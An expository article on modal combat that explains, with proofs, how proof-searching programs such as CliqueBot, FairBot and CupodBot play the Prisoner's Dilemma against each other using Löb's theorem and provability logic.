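# Modal combat: program agents that cooperate with their peers and cannot be exploited

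## What does it take to play well when each player can read the other's program?

Modal combat is a family of one-shot games between computer programs, in which each program reads its opponent's source code before acting. The game is usually the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the programs choose their moves by looking for mathematical proofs about what the opponent will do. The name comes from modal logic, which deals with operators such as "it is necessary that". In modal combat the operator means "it is provable that". Most of the theory goes back to a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held in Berkeley, California, in April 2013, and to the resulting paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Barasz, Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that cooperates with others of its kind, that no opponent can exploit, and that does not cooperate when it gains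 nothing by doing so. Earlier programs had some of these properties but not all.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). The first number in each cell is Row's payoff, and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

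Game theorists give the four payoffs letters: T = 3 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 2 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the same numbers and lists three arguments for defecting. He considers dominance the strongest. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating; if Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does. Defection is also the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 1, while cooperation might bring 0. Finally, mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Repeating the game a fixed number of times doesn't change the outcome. Both players defect in the last round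 because nothing follows it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before that, and so on back to the first.

The trouble is that two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 2 each.

Anatol Rapoport put forward an argument for cooperating in 1966. Suppose both players are fully rational and each knows this about the other. Row can then reason that Column is in the same position, thinks the same way, and will reach the same decision. The only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1, so Row should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter revived the argument in 1983 and called this reasoning "superrationality". It has not convinced many people. Rapoport did not press it and later supported a different resolution, and Howard notes that most players in a tournament Hofstadter ran seem to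 have accepted the dominance argument and defected.

The two arguments differ in whether Row may hold Column's choice fixed. The dominance argument holds it fixed when comparing Row's options. The argument from similarity lets it vary with Row's choice, although Row has no influence over it. Decision theorists still dispute whether a rational player may reason in the second way, and the dispute is hard to settle while "rational" and "similar" remain vague. Barasz and colleagues replace the vague assumption with the stronger and more definite one that each player has some ability to predict the other.

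### Games between programs

Ken Binmore suggested in the 1980s how to make that ability precise. He modelled the players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer program, and let them exchange Gödel numbers before play. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes the full text of a program or formula, so exchanging them lets each player read the other's source code. Binmore still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Preston McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard, in 1988, each found a program that cooperates safely in this setting. Howard learned of McAfee's result only as his own paper was going to press.

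Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, rediscovered the same program and developed a general theory of the setting. In a program game, each player submits a program. The computer runs each program with the other's text as input, each run returns C or D, and the table above gives the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. The payoffs are defined only if every program returns an answer, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a programming language without loops.

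The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each arrived at a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot.

Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to another program X, the texts no longer match and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if X defects or 0 if X cooperates, both less than 2. A cleverer X would do no better, because CliqueBot defects against every program whose text differs from its own.

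The dominance argument still holds for a player who chooses an action against a fixed opposing action. In the program game, the opponent's action can depend on the text of the program one submits, so DefectBot is no longer the best choice against every opponent. Against CliqueBot, submitting DefectBot earns 1, while submitting CliqueBot earns 2.

Howard worked out the scores for a small tournament in which five copies of DefectBot and five of CliqueBot (he calls it MIRROR) each play every other entrant once. A DefectBot gets 1 point from each of its nine opponents, which all defect against it, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 points from each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. He adds that in a population of only CliqueBots, a small group of invading programs would do badly and die out.

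Equilibrium is a weak test of a program, however. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium too, since a player who switches to anything else still faces a defector and gets at most 1. Tennenholtz proves more generally that program equilibria can produce any outcome that meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach it with some combination of strategies, possibly randomised ones, and it must give each player at least the payoff that the others could hold that player to by acting together. The construction extends CliqueBot. All players submit the same program, which plays the agreed part if all the texts match and otherwise plays whatever hurts the deviator most. Similar theorems hold for repeated games, where the threat of later punishment deters deviation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player can be sure of 1, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify, and the theorem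 gives no reason to expect one over the other. Telling good programs from bad ones requires looking at how each program fares against many different opponents.

### Three demands on a program

The first requirement is that a program cooperate with its peers. A peer is an opponent that cooperates under a condition similar to the program's own, even if its code is written differently.

The second is that the program should be unexploitable. Barasz and colleagues define an agent X as unexploitable if no agent Y can defect against X while X cooperates with Y. An unexploitable agent never receives the payoff of 0. The definition covers all possible opponents, including ones written to trick X.

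The third demand is that the program should not cooperate with opponents that would have cooperated anyway, such as CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Defecting against CooperateBot earns 3, while cooperating earns 2. Many readers find this demand ugly because it looks like punishing trust. Barasz and colleagues reply that it is too tempting to think of CooperateBot as a person, and they compare it to a cold virus. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it does not. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels bound to repay it by going out and spreading it. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the point that one does not want an agent to make concessions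 to rocks that happened not to fall on it. Anything that does not predict the agent's behaviour can look like a CooperateBot or a DefectBot.

The reply is that the payoffs in the table are meant to include everything the player cares about. Someone who cares how CooperateBot fares, or who would feel bad about betraying it, has different payoffs and may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs as given, the third demand amounts only to preferring 3 to 2. It doesn't call for defecting against peers, because a peer's cooperation is conditional and a program that defects against it will usually lose that cooperation.

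| Agent | Cooperates with peers | Unexploitable | Defects against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No: gets 0 against DefectBot | No: gets 2 where 3 was available |
| DefectBot | No: gets 1 even against its own copy | Yes | Yes |
| CliqueBot | Exact copies only | Yes | Yes |

CliqueBot cannot be exploited because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which runs the same test and so cooperates back. Its only failing is in the first column.

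### Why matching source code is fragile

To compare an opponent's text with its own, CliqueBot needs access to its own text. A program cannot contain a complete copy of itself, since the copy would have to contain a further copy, and so on. Howard gets round this by splitting the program in two. The first half holds the instructions, and the second half is a quotation of the first half. The instructions check that the opponent's first half matches the quotation and that its second half is the same quotation. Programmers call this trick quining. Howard wrote it out in English and as a 37-line BASIC program. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that the trick is available in general for programs, and the diagonal lemma guarantees the same for formulas of arithmetic. Every agent in modal combat that refers to itself relies on one of these theorems.

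Howard also saw that his program defects against programs that differ from it only trivially. If someone adds spaces to one of its lines and changes the stored quotation to match, the new program recognises itself in exactly the same way as the original, but the two defect on each other. Adding a comment has the same effect. If the author adds the spaces but forgets to update the quotation, the altered program recognises the original and cooperates, while the original finds no match and defects, so the altered program scores 0 and the original scores 3.

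*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, points out that Howard's and McAfee's own CliqueBots would have defected against each other if run on a suitable interpreter. The two men had the same idea independently, but Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee specified his as a formula in the language of recursion theory. The paper describes a population of CliqueBots by different authors as "akin to an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Critch (2016) calls the test for program equality "a fragile condition". Two CliqueBots can be in equilibrium, but the players must agree beforehand on every character they submit, and players who can do that have already solved much of their coordination problem.

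A looser test is for a program to carry a list of acceptable opponents and cooperate with any program on it. The programmer would then have to know all the worthwhile opponents in advance and check that each one cooperates back, so the programmer would still be doing the reasoning instead of the program. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs could then recognise each other even if they differed in everything else they do. This lets a program cooperate with somewhat more opponents, but the subroutines still have to be identical. Howard says "a genuine problem" remains, which is how to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without being open to exploitation by those that do not cooperate in return.

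### Why simulation does not end

If a program's text is a poor guide, the natural alternative is to look at what the program does. Let A be a program that runs its opponent on A's own source code and returns the same answer, C or D. A works well against simple opponents. Against DefectBot, the simulation returns D at once, so A defects. A can also handle a CliqueBot with unusual spacing in its source code.

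Now suppose A plays a second program B that works the same way. A starts by running B on A. The simulated B starts by running A on B, and that inner A starts by running B on A again. The simulations nest forever and none returns an answer, so A and B never move. The method works against opponents that do not simulate, but it fails against the peers that are the reason to want it. Howard noticed this regress and concluded that the rules must limit computing time. Simulations can also be designed to stop.

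Predicting the opponent's move and picking the best reply doesn't help either. By the dominance argument, D is the best reply to both C and D, so a program that does this defects whatever it predicts. Cooperation requires a rule that ties a program's own action to its opponent's.

Even with unlimited computing time, the behaviour of A and B would be unclear. Each cooperates if and only if the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-consistent, and the conditions don't determine which occurs. If B instead did the opposite of whatever A does, no outcome would be self-consistent. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, looked for self-consistent outcomes directly. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several such outcomes or none, so the approach does not give players an algorithm they could submit.

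### Proofs about programs

A proof can establish what a computation will return without anyone running it. For example, we can prove that the first million odd numbers sum to a million squared without adding them up. So instead of running its opponent, a program can search for a proof that the opponent cooperates, and cooperate if it finds one. FairBot, the basic agent of modal combat, works this way.

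Proofs need a system of axioms, and the usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which covers the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. PA describes only numbers, but a program's text can be encoded as a number, called its Gödel number, and so can a complete record of the steps the program takes. The claim "program X, given the text of Y, returns C" can therefore be translated into a statement about numbers, which PA can prove, disprove, or in some cases neither.

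Proofs are also finite texts, and a program can check line by line whether a text is a valid proof in PA. So PA can also express statements about provability. For any statement φ, the formula □φ is the statement of arithmetic that encodes "φ has a proof in PA". If φ is "Y cooperates with X", then □φ is the claim that PA has a proof that Y cooperates with X, and this claim can be used in further proofs. When PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because the proof of φ can be checked within PA.

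A program that looks for a proof of a statement by trying every possible proof will find one if it exists, and otherwise will search for ever. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore idealise their agents by giving each one an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a given statement has a proof. An agent that runs on a real computer needs a limit on the length of the proofs it tries.

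An agent that acts on proofs relies on its formal system being sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true. If PA is sound, an agent that cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates cannot be exploited, because whenever it cooperates, the opponent does too. If PA proved falsehoods, the agent could find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, cooperate, and score 0. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound because its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers.

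Consistency is a weaker property than soundness. A system is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. With ⊥ standing for some fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1, the consistency of PA is the statement ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of ⊥". A sound system must be consistent, as contradictions are not true. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove this statement about itself. The argument uses the same kind of self-reference as CliqueBot:

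1. By the diagonal lemma there is a statement G that is equivalent, provably in PA, to "PA does not prove G".
2. Suppose PA proved G. It could then verify that proof, and so would also prove □G. But G is equivalent to the denial of □G, so PA would have proved a contradiction. Hence if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.
3. PA can carry out step 2 itself. So PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G", and the second half of that sentence is equivalent to G.
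4. If PA could also prove that it is consistent, it would have a proof of G. By step 2, a consistent PA has no such proof.

The same conclusion follows at once from Löb's theorem, a later result on which the cooperation between proof-searching agents depends.

The solution is to add the missing consistency statement as an axiom. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA+1 therefore proves PA's consistency in one line, but it does not prove its own, because Gödel's argument applies to it too. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, which is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, and each further PA+n adds the consistency of the system before it. If PA is sound, the axiom added to form PA+1 is true, so PA+1 is also sound, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

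In modal combat the difference already matters for an opponent as simple as DefectBot. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects against any X, but it cannot prove that *there is no proof* that DefectBot cooperates with X. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would have to prove its own consistency to rule out such a proof. In PA+1 one can reason that PA proves that DefectBot defects and that PA is consistent, so PA does not prove the opposite. LaVictoire and colleagues call this distinction essential. An agent that cooperates only on proof defects when no proof exists, so predicting its defection requires knowing that there is no proof. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects here, but PA does not.

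## How can two agents that each wait for proof of cooperation end up cooperating?

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. If X(Y) = C stands for "X cooperates when it plays Y", the rule for every opponent X is:

FairBot(X) = C ↔ □(X(FairBot) = C)

The sign ↔ means "if and only if". FairBot's name appears on both sides, so the program has to refer to its own source code, which it can do by quining, as CliqueBot does.

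Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the main result about FairBot, that it cooperates with itself. They reproduce his proof from an unpublished draft, which LaVictoire and colleagues date to 2012. Slepnev had raised the question in a 2010 forum post, *AI cooperation in practice*, under the name cousin_it. Each of his two programs searched for a proof that both programs would return the same answer, and cooperated if it found one. This condition differs slightly from FairBot's, but the puzzle is much the same. Slepnev thought the programs would cooperate, but warned readers that he had been studying the logic for only four days. His wiki page of the same title sets out the argument in twelve steps.

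If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because every opponent it cooperates with also cooperates. It can still defect against a cooperator if PA cannot prove that the opponent cooperates.

The outcome is much less obvious when FairBot plays a copy of itself, because its rule seems to allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If PA proves that both copies cooperate, each copy finds the proof it was looking for and cooperates. If PA has no such proof, both copies defect.

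Two such agents can cooperate because a finite proof of their cooperation exists, thanks to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Most people who meet the puzzle expect them to defect. At several talks, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*) asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot, which is FairBot with a limit on the length of the proofs it searches, would do against a copy of itself. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. They usually reasoned that, to cooperate, the program would have to prove that its copy proves that the program proves that its copy proves, and so on, and that no finite proof could contain the whole chain.

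### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, for any statement φ, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. The formula □φ → φ means "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ".

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ. This is surprising at first, because anyone who trusts PA accepts □φ → φ for every φ, since it means only that φ is true if PA proves it. For example, let φ be the contradiction ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove ⊥ by Löb's theorem. So a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

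The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □, known as the provability conditions:

- Necessitation: if PA proves α, then PA proves □α, because it can check the proof.
- Distribution: PA proves □(α → β) → (□α → □β). Given a proof of α → β and a proof of α, one can join them and add β as a last line.
- Internal necessitation: PA proves □α → □□α. The reasoning behind necessitation can itself be carried out in PA.

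It also uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence ψ that PA proves is equivalent to □ψ → φ. ψ means "if this sentence has a proof, then φ".

Curry's paradox is about a similar sentence, "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its "if" part holds, so the moon is made of cheese. We have now shown that *if* the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese. This is what the sentence says, so it is true, and the moon is made of cheese. Löb's proof follows the same steps with "has a proof" in place of "is true". The change blocks the paradox because going from "φ has a proof" to φ now requires a separate premise, □φ → φ, which PA does not prove for every φ.

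Assume, then, that PA proves □φ → φ. Every line below is a theorem of PA.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | One direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Necessitation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Distribution again, inside line 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | Internal necessitation |
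| 7 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | Line 9 and the other direction of line 1 |
| 11 | □ψ | Necessitation, from line 10 |
| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ at all, however false. The assumption enters only at line 8.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". When FairBot is its own opponent, its rule becomes φ ↔ □φ. So PA proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. Each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and each gets 2.

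Löb had been working on a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. The statement φ is such a sentence. It is equivalent to its own provability, and it has a proof. Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to its own *un*provability, is true but has no proof.

The one-line argument relies on the two agents being the same program, which Barasz and colleagues call "a tidy logical accident". A second version of the proof does without it. Suppose that two programmers write FairBots separately, in different languages, and call them FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". With ∧ for "and", PA proves each of the following:

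1. □B → A and □A → B. These come straight from the two programs' rules: FairBot₁ cooperates if B has a proof, and FairBot₂ cooperates if A has one.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two parts of step 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof that both statements hold gives a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from steps 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

PA only has to prove from the source code that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. The programs' texts don't need to match, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages, a difference that would have made Howard's and McAfee's CliqueBots defect against each other. Within limits, the two FairBots can even use different formal systems.

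Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A player who switches programs could score more than 2 only by defecting while the remaining FairBot cooperates, which scores 3. No program can do this, because FairBot is unexploitable. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, make the same argument for DupocBot. They also report that A. M. Berns has formalised the agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

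### Why the symmetry breaks toward cooperation

The simulating programs described earlier each cooperate if and only if the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both possible. If φ is the statement that they cooperate, their rules amount to φ ↔ φ, which holds whether φ is true or false. FairBot's rule instead gives φ ↔ □φ, where □φ means that PA proves φ. By Löb's theorem, any statement that PA proves equivalent to its own provability is provable, so φ is provable and the FairBots cooperate. Mutual defection looked consistent only because we had assumed that PA has no proof of cooperation, and that assumption is false.

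A parallel argument does not prove that the FairBots defect. It would need the premise □¬φ → ¬φ, "if PA proves that FairBot defects against its copy, then it does defect". FairBot's rule depends only on proofs of cooperation, and it defects only when there is none. In a consistent system, a proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation, but PA cannot prove that it is consistent. The premise is therefore not a theorem of PA, and Löb's theorem does not apply. LaVictoire gives the same explanation more briefly in the forum post that announced the paper by Barasz and colleagues.

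The outcome therefore depends on which action the program takes when it finds a proof. Another of Slepnev's examples shows this with a program that has no opponent. The program searches for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. Slepnev shows that it returns 1 if the search goes far enough. The same argument fails for 2, because a proof that the program returns 2 would make it return 2 only if it had not already found a proof for 1, and PA cannot rule out that earlier proof without assuming its own consistency.

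Swapping the two actions in FairBot's rule gives an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues define this agent as CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and Duclaux and colleagues call it CupodBot. It seems more generous than FairBot because it cooperates when it finds no proof. If its proof system is sound, it also never exploits its opponent, because it defects only against opponents that defect. Many readers expect CupodBot to reach mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot.

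Two CupodBots defect on each other. Let δ be "CupodBot defects against CupodBot". By the agent's rule, δ ↔ □δ, so PA proves □δ → δ, and by Löb's theorem it proves δ. Each copy finds the proof that the other defects, and so defects itself. Critch and colleagues prove this for agents with a sufficiently large limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues show that swapping C and D everywhere in a pair of programs, including in the statements the programs try to prove, swaps C and D in the outcome. This swap turns FairBot into CupodBot, so a proof that two FairBots cooperate becomes a proof that two CupodBots defect.

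FairBot and CupodBot can also play each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates only if PA has no proof that FairBot defects. So FairBot needs a proof that some statement has no proof. PA has no such proof, since that would amount to proving its own consistency, so FairBot defects. CupodBot defects only if PA proves that FairBot defects, which again amounts to proving that some statement has no proof. PA has no proof of this either, so CupodBot cooperates. FairBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0. The question is harder when proof length is limited. Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome but did not prove it, and Duclaux and colleagues have since proved it for a particular proof system.

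### Is the argument circular?

Neither FairBot has to wait for the other to finish, as it would if each ran the other's code the way the simulating programs do. FairBot instead searches finite texts for a valid proof, and whether such a proof exists doesn't depend on when, or even whether, the other program looks for it. The endless chain of "proves that the other proves" never has to be written out either, because the single sentence ψ replaces it by referring to its own proof.

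The premise of Löb's theorem, □φ → φ, means that the FairBots cooperate if there is a proof that they do. This follows from FairBot's source code, because the program cooperates if it finds the proof. A more serious objection is that the argument is circular, since the premise mentions a proof that nobody has yet shown to exist. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) answers this by distinguishing "PA proves φ", a claim made from outside PA that a certain finite proof exists, from □φ, a sentence of arithmetic that can appear inside PA's own proofs. The premise asserts only the conditional, so it assumes neither of these.

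If PA proves that a statement would be true if it were provable, then PA also proves the statement. This is surprising because a similar conditional isn't enough to convince people. A bank might fail if all its customers expected it to, but that alone doesn't make anyone expect it to fail.

The argument does not assume its conclusion. If it did, it would work for any conclusion, but it fails for "DefectBot cooperates". PA would have to prove the premise "if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, then DefectBot cooperates". DefectBot ignores proofs and always defects, and PA proves that it does. To prove the premise, PA would therefore have to prove that it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, which, as we have seen, it cannot do.

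Slepnev's program cooperates if it finds a proof that both players return the same answer. In the discussion under his original post, Slepnev explained that it defects against a rock that always defects. This is puzzling because both players then return the same answer, so it seems the program should be able to prove this and cooperate, which would make the answers differ. Slepnev's explanation was that if the program cooperated, it would have found a proof of something false, and a correct proof system contains no such proof. The program cannot use this reasoning itself, because it would have to prove that its own proof system is correct. If we ignore the limit on proof length, "the program defects against the rock" is equivalent to "PA does not prove that the program defects against the rock". This is another form of Gödel's sentence G, which is true but unprovable. Several commenters on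 *AI cooperation in practice* mistakenly assumed that the program could prove whatever they could see to be true.

Critch and colleagues find the standard proof correct but "somewhat intuitively unsatisfying", because ψ is hard to connect with anything the agents do. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof, which begins by stating that it is itself a proof of cooperation. They illustrate the idea with two institutions that have inspected each other's rules, culture and staff. Each has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Their representatives sign a document that predicts, from the inspection records, that both will cooperate. The document is not a contract, and nobody enforces it. Both institutions can read it and follow its reasoning, and their policies then lead them to cooperate as predicted. Institutions with CupodBot's policy could instead both defect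 as a result of learning more about each other. A later result, Payor's lemma, avoids Löb's theorem for agents with a slightly different rule. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* reports that this takes about 6 lines of logic instead of 18.

This is an illustration, not a theorem about institutions. Barasz and colleagues think governments and companies may resemble their agents more closely than individual people do, but do not consider the application straightforward. The theorem requires each side to read the other's rules without error and always follow its own.

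### What FairBot gives up

FairBot's results against the agents introduced so far are as follows.

| Opponent | FairBot plays | Opponent plays | FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | D | D | 1 |
| CliqueBot | D | D | 1 |
| CupodBot | D | C | 3 |
| Another FairBot | C | C | 2 |
| CooperateBot | C | C | 2 |

CliqueBot defects because FairBot's text differs from its own, and FairBot defects in return. Neither agent could have done better by changing its move in that match, since cooperating with a defector scores 0.

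CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, and this is easily provable in PA, so FairBot finds the proof and cooperates with it. FairBot gets 2, but it would have gotten 3 by defecting. It therefore meets the demands to cooperate with peers and to avoid being exploited, but not the demand to defect against opponents that would cooperate anyway.

The loss follows from FairBot's rule, which depends only on whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. PA proves this for both CooperateBot and another FairBot, so FairBot cooperates with both. But FairBot defects against DefectBot, while CooperateBot cooperates with it. PrudentBot, the agent that Barasz and colleagues prefer, also checks how its opponent acts against DefectBot.

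## What is a modal agent, and how is a match between two of them worked out?

Each match so far has needed its own argument about what PA can and cannot prove. Those arguments used only the two agents' rules and general facts about provability, such as Löb's theorem. Logicians have collected these general facts in a small formal system called provability logic. Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent, roughly, as one whose rule is a formula of this logic. A short calculation then gives the outcome of any match between two modal agents, without a search for a proof.

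### Provability logic

The standard provability logic is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain letters such as p and q, which stand for arbitrary statements, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives, and □. GL has three kinds of axiom:

- Tautologies: every formula that ordinary propositional logic makes true, such as p → p.
- Distribution: □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- Löb's axiom: □(□p → p) → □p.

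GL also has two inference rules: modus ponens, which gives ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and necessitation, which gives □φ when φ is a theorem of GL.

Löb's axiom is Löb's theorem written as a single formula. The third provability condition, □p → □□p, is not listed because it follows from the others. Let q be p ∧ □p. If p is true, then □q → q is true, because □q implies □p, and p and □p together make q. So GL proves p → (□q → q), and by necessitation and distribution it proves □p → □(□q → q). By Löb's axiom, □(□q → q) implies □q, which implies □□p.

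The formula □p → p is missing from GL for a different reason. GL proves a formula only if PA proves every instance of it, meaning every statement that results from replacing its letters with sentences of arithmetic, and PA does not prove every instance of □p → p. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, that GL proves a formula if PA proves all its instances, so GL leaves out no general law of provability that PA can establish.

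Unlike PA, GL is decidable, so a computer can always determine whether GL proves a given formula. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Modal combat* notes that in exchange GL is less expressive, since it has no quantifiers such as "for every agent". Barasz and colleagues give an example of an agent that this excludes. It cooperates with Y if some formal system proves that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable. Being unexploitable is a claim about every possible opponent, so the agent's rule cannot be written as a formula of GL.

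### The definition

In the original paper, an agent is a formula of arithmetic with one free variable. Substituting an opponent's Gödel number for the variable gives a statement, and the agent cooperates with that opponent if the statement is true and defects if it is false. This definition avoids the question of whether a program halts. Below, X(Z) is short for X(Z) = C.

An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank lower than k, and a formula φ of GL such that, for every agent Z, PA proves

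X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

φ must also be *fully modalized*, meaning that every letter in it is inside a box. X's action can therefore depend only on what PA can prove about how the opponent acts against X and against a fixed list of simpler agents.

Four of the agents introduced so far don't need such a list. In their formulas, p stands for Z(X), the statement that the opponent cooperates with the agent.

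| Agent | Formula φ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | Always cooperate |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | Never cooperate |
| FairBot | □p | Cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates |
| CupodBot | ¬□¬p | Cooperate unless PA proves that the opponent defects |

All four have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1, because its rule refers to DefectBot. Since each agent refers only to agents of lower rank, any chain of references reaches rank 0 after finitely many steps. Barasz and colleagues compare this restriction to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which also blocks circular definitions.

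An agent's rank depends on which agents it refers to besides its opponent, not on how many boxes its formula has, although Arbital also describes rank as a count of boxes. For example, an agent with the formula □□p cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Its formula has one box inside another, but its rank is 0 because it refers to no agent besides its opponent.

Modal agents can also use systems stronger than PA. PA+1 proves a statement q exactly when PA proves that q follows from the consistency of PA, so "PA+1 proves q" becomes □(¬□⊥ → q). An agent's formula may also mention the agent's own action, if the mention is inside a box. Barasz and colleagues prove that this adds no new agents, because the formula can always be rewritten without the mention. So Slepnev's 2010 program, which searches for a proof that both players return the same answer, is a modal agent.

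### Why every letter must stand inside a box

If the definition allowed rules without a box, an agent could use the simulating programs' rule, X(Z) ↔ Z(X). Against a copy of the agent, this rule would become p ↔ p, which both actions satisfy. The opposite rule, X(Z) ↔ ¬Z(X), would become p ↔ ¬p, which neither action satisfies.

Putting the letters inside boxes removes both problems. According to the *fixed-point theorem* for GL, if every p in the formula φ(p) is inside a box, the equation p ↔ φ(p) has a solution that does not contain p, meaning a formula ψ without p such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). Here are the solutions of four simple equations.

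| Equation | Solution | Where the equation comes up |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | FairBot against its copy |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | ⊥ | CupodBot against its copy |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | Slepnev's program against a rock that always defects |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | Gödel's sentence G |

The last line shows that G is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

The solution is also unique. If PA proves that two sentences p and p′ both satisfy the equation, then PA proves p ↔ p′. The proof uses Löb's theorem again. If PA proves p ↔ p′, then replacing p with p′ inside any box doesn't change the truth of the whole. Since φ contains p only inside boxes, φ(p) and φ(p′) are equivalent, and so p and p′ are too. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if p ↔ p′ has a proof, then p ↔ p′. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p ↔ p′.

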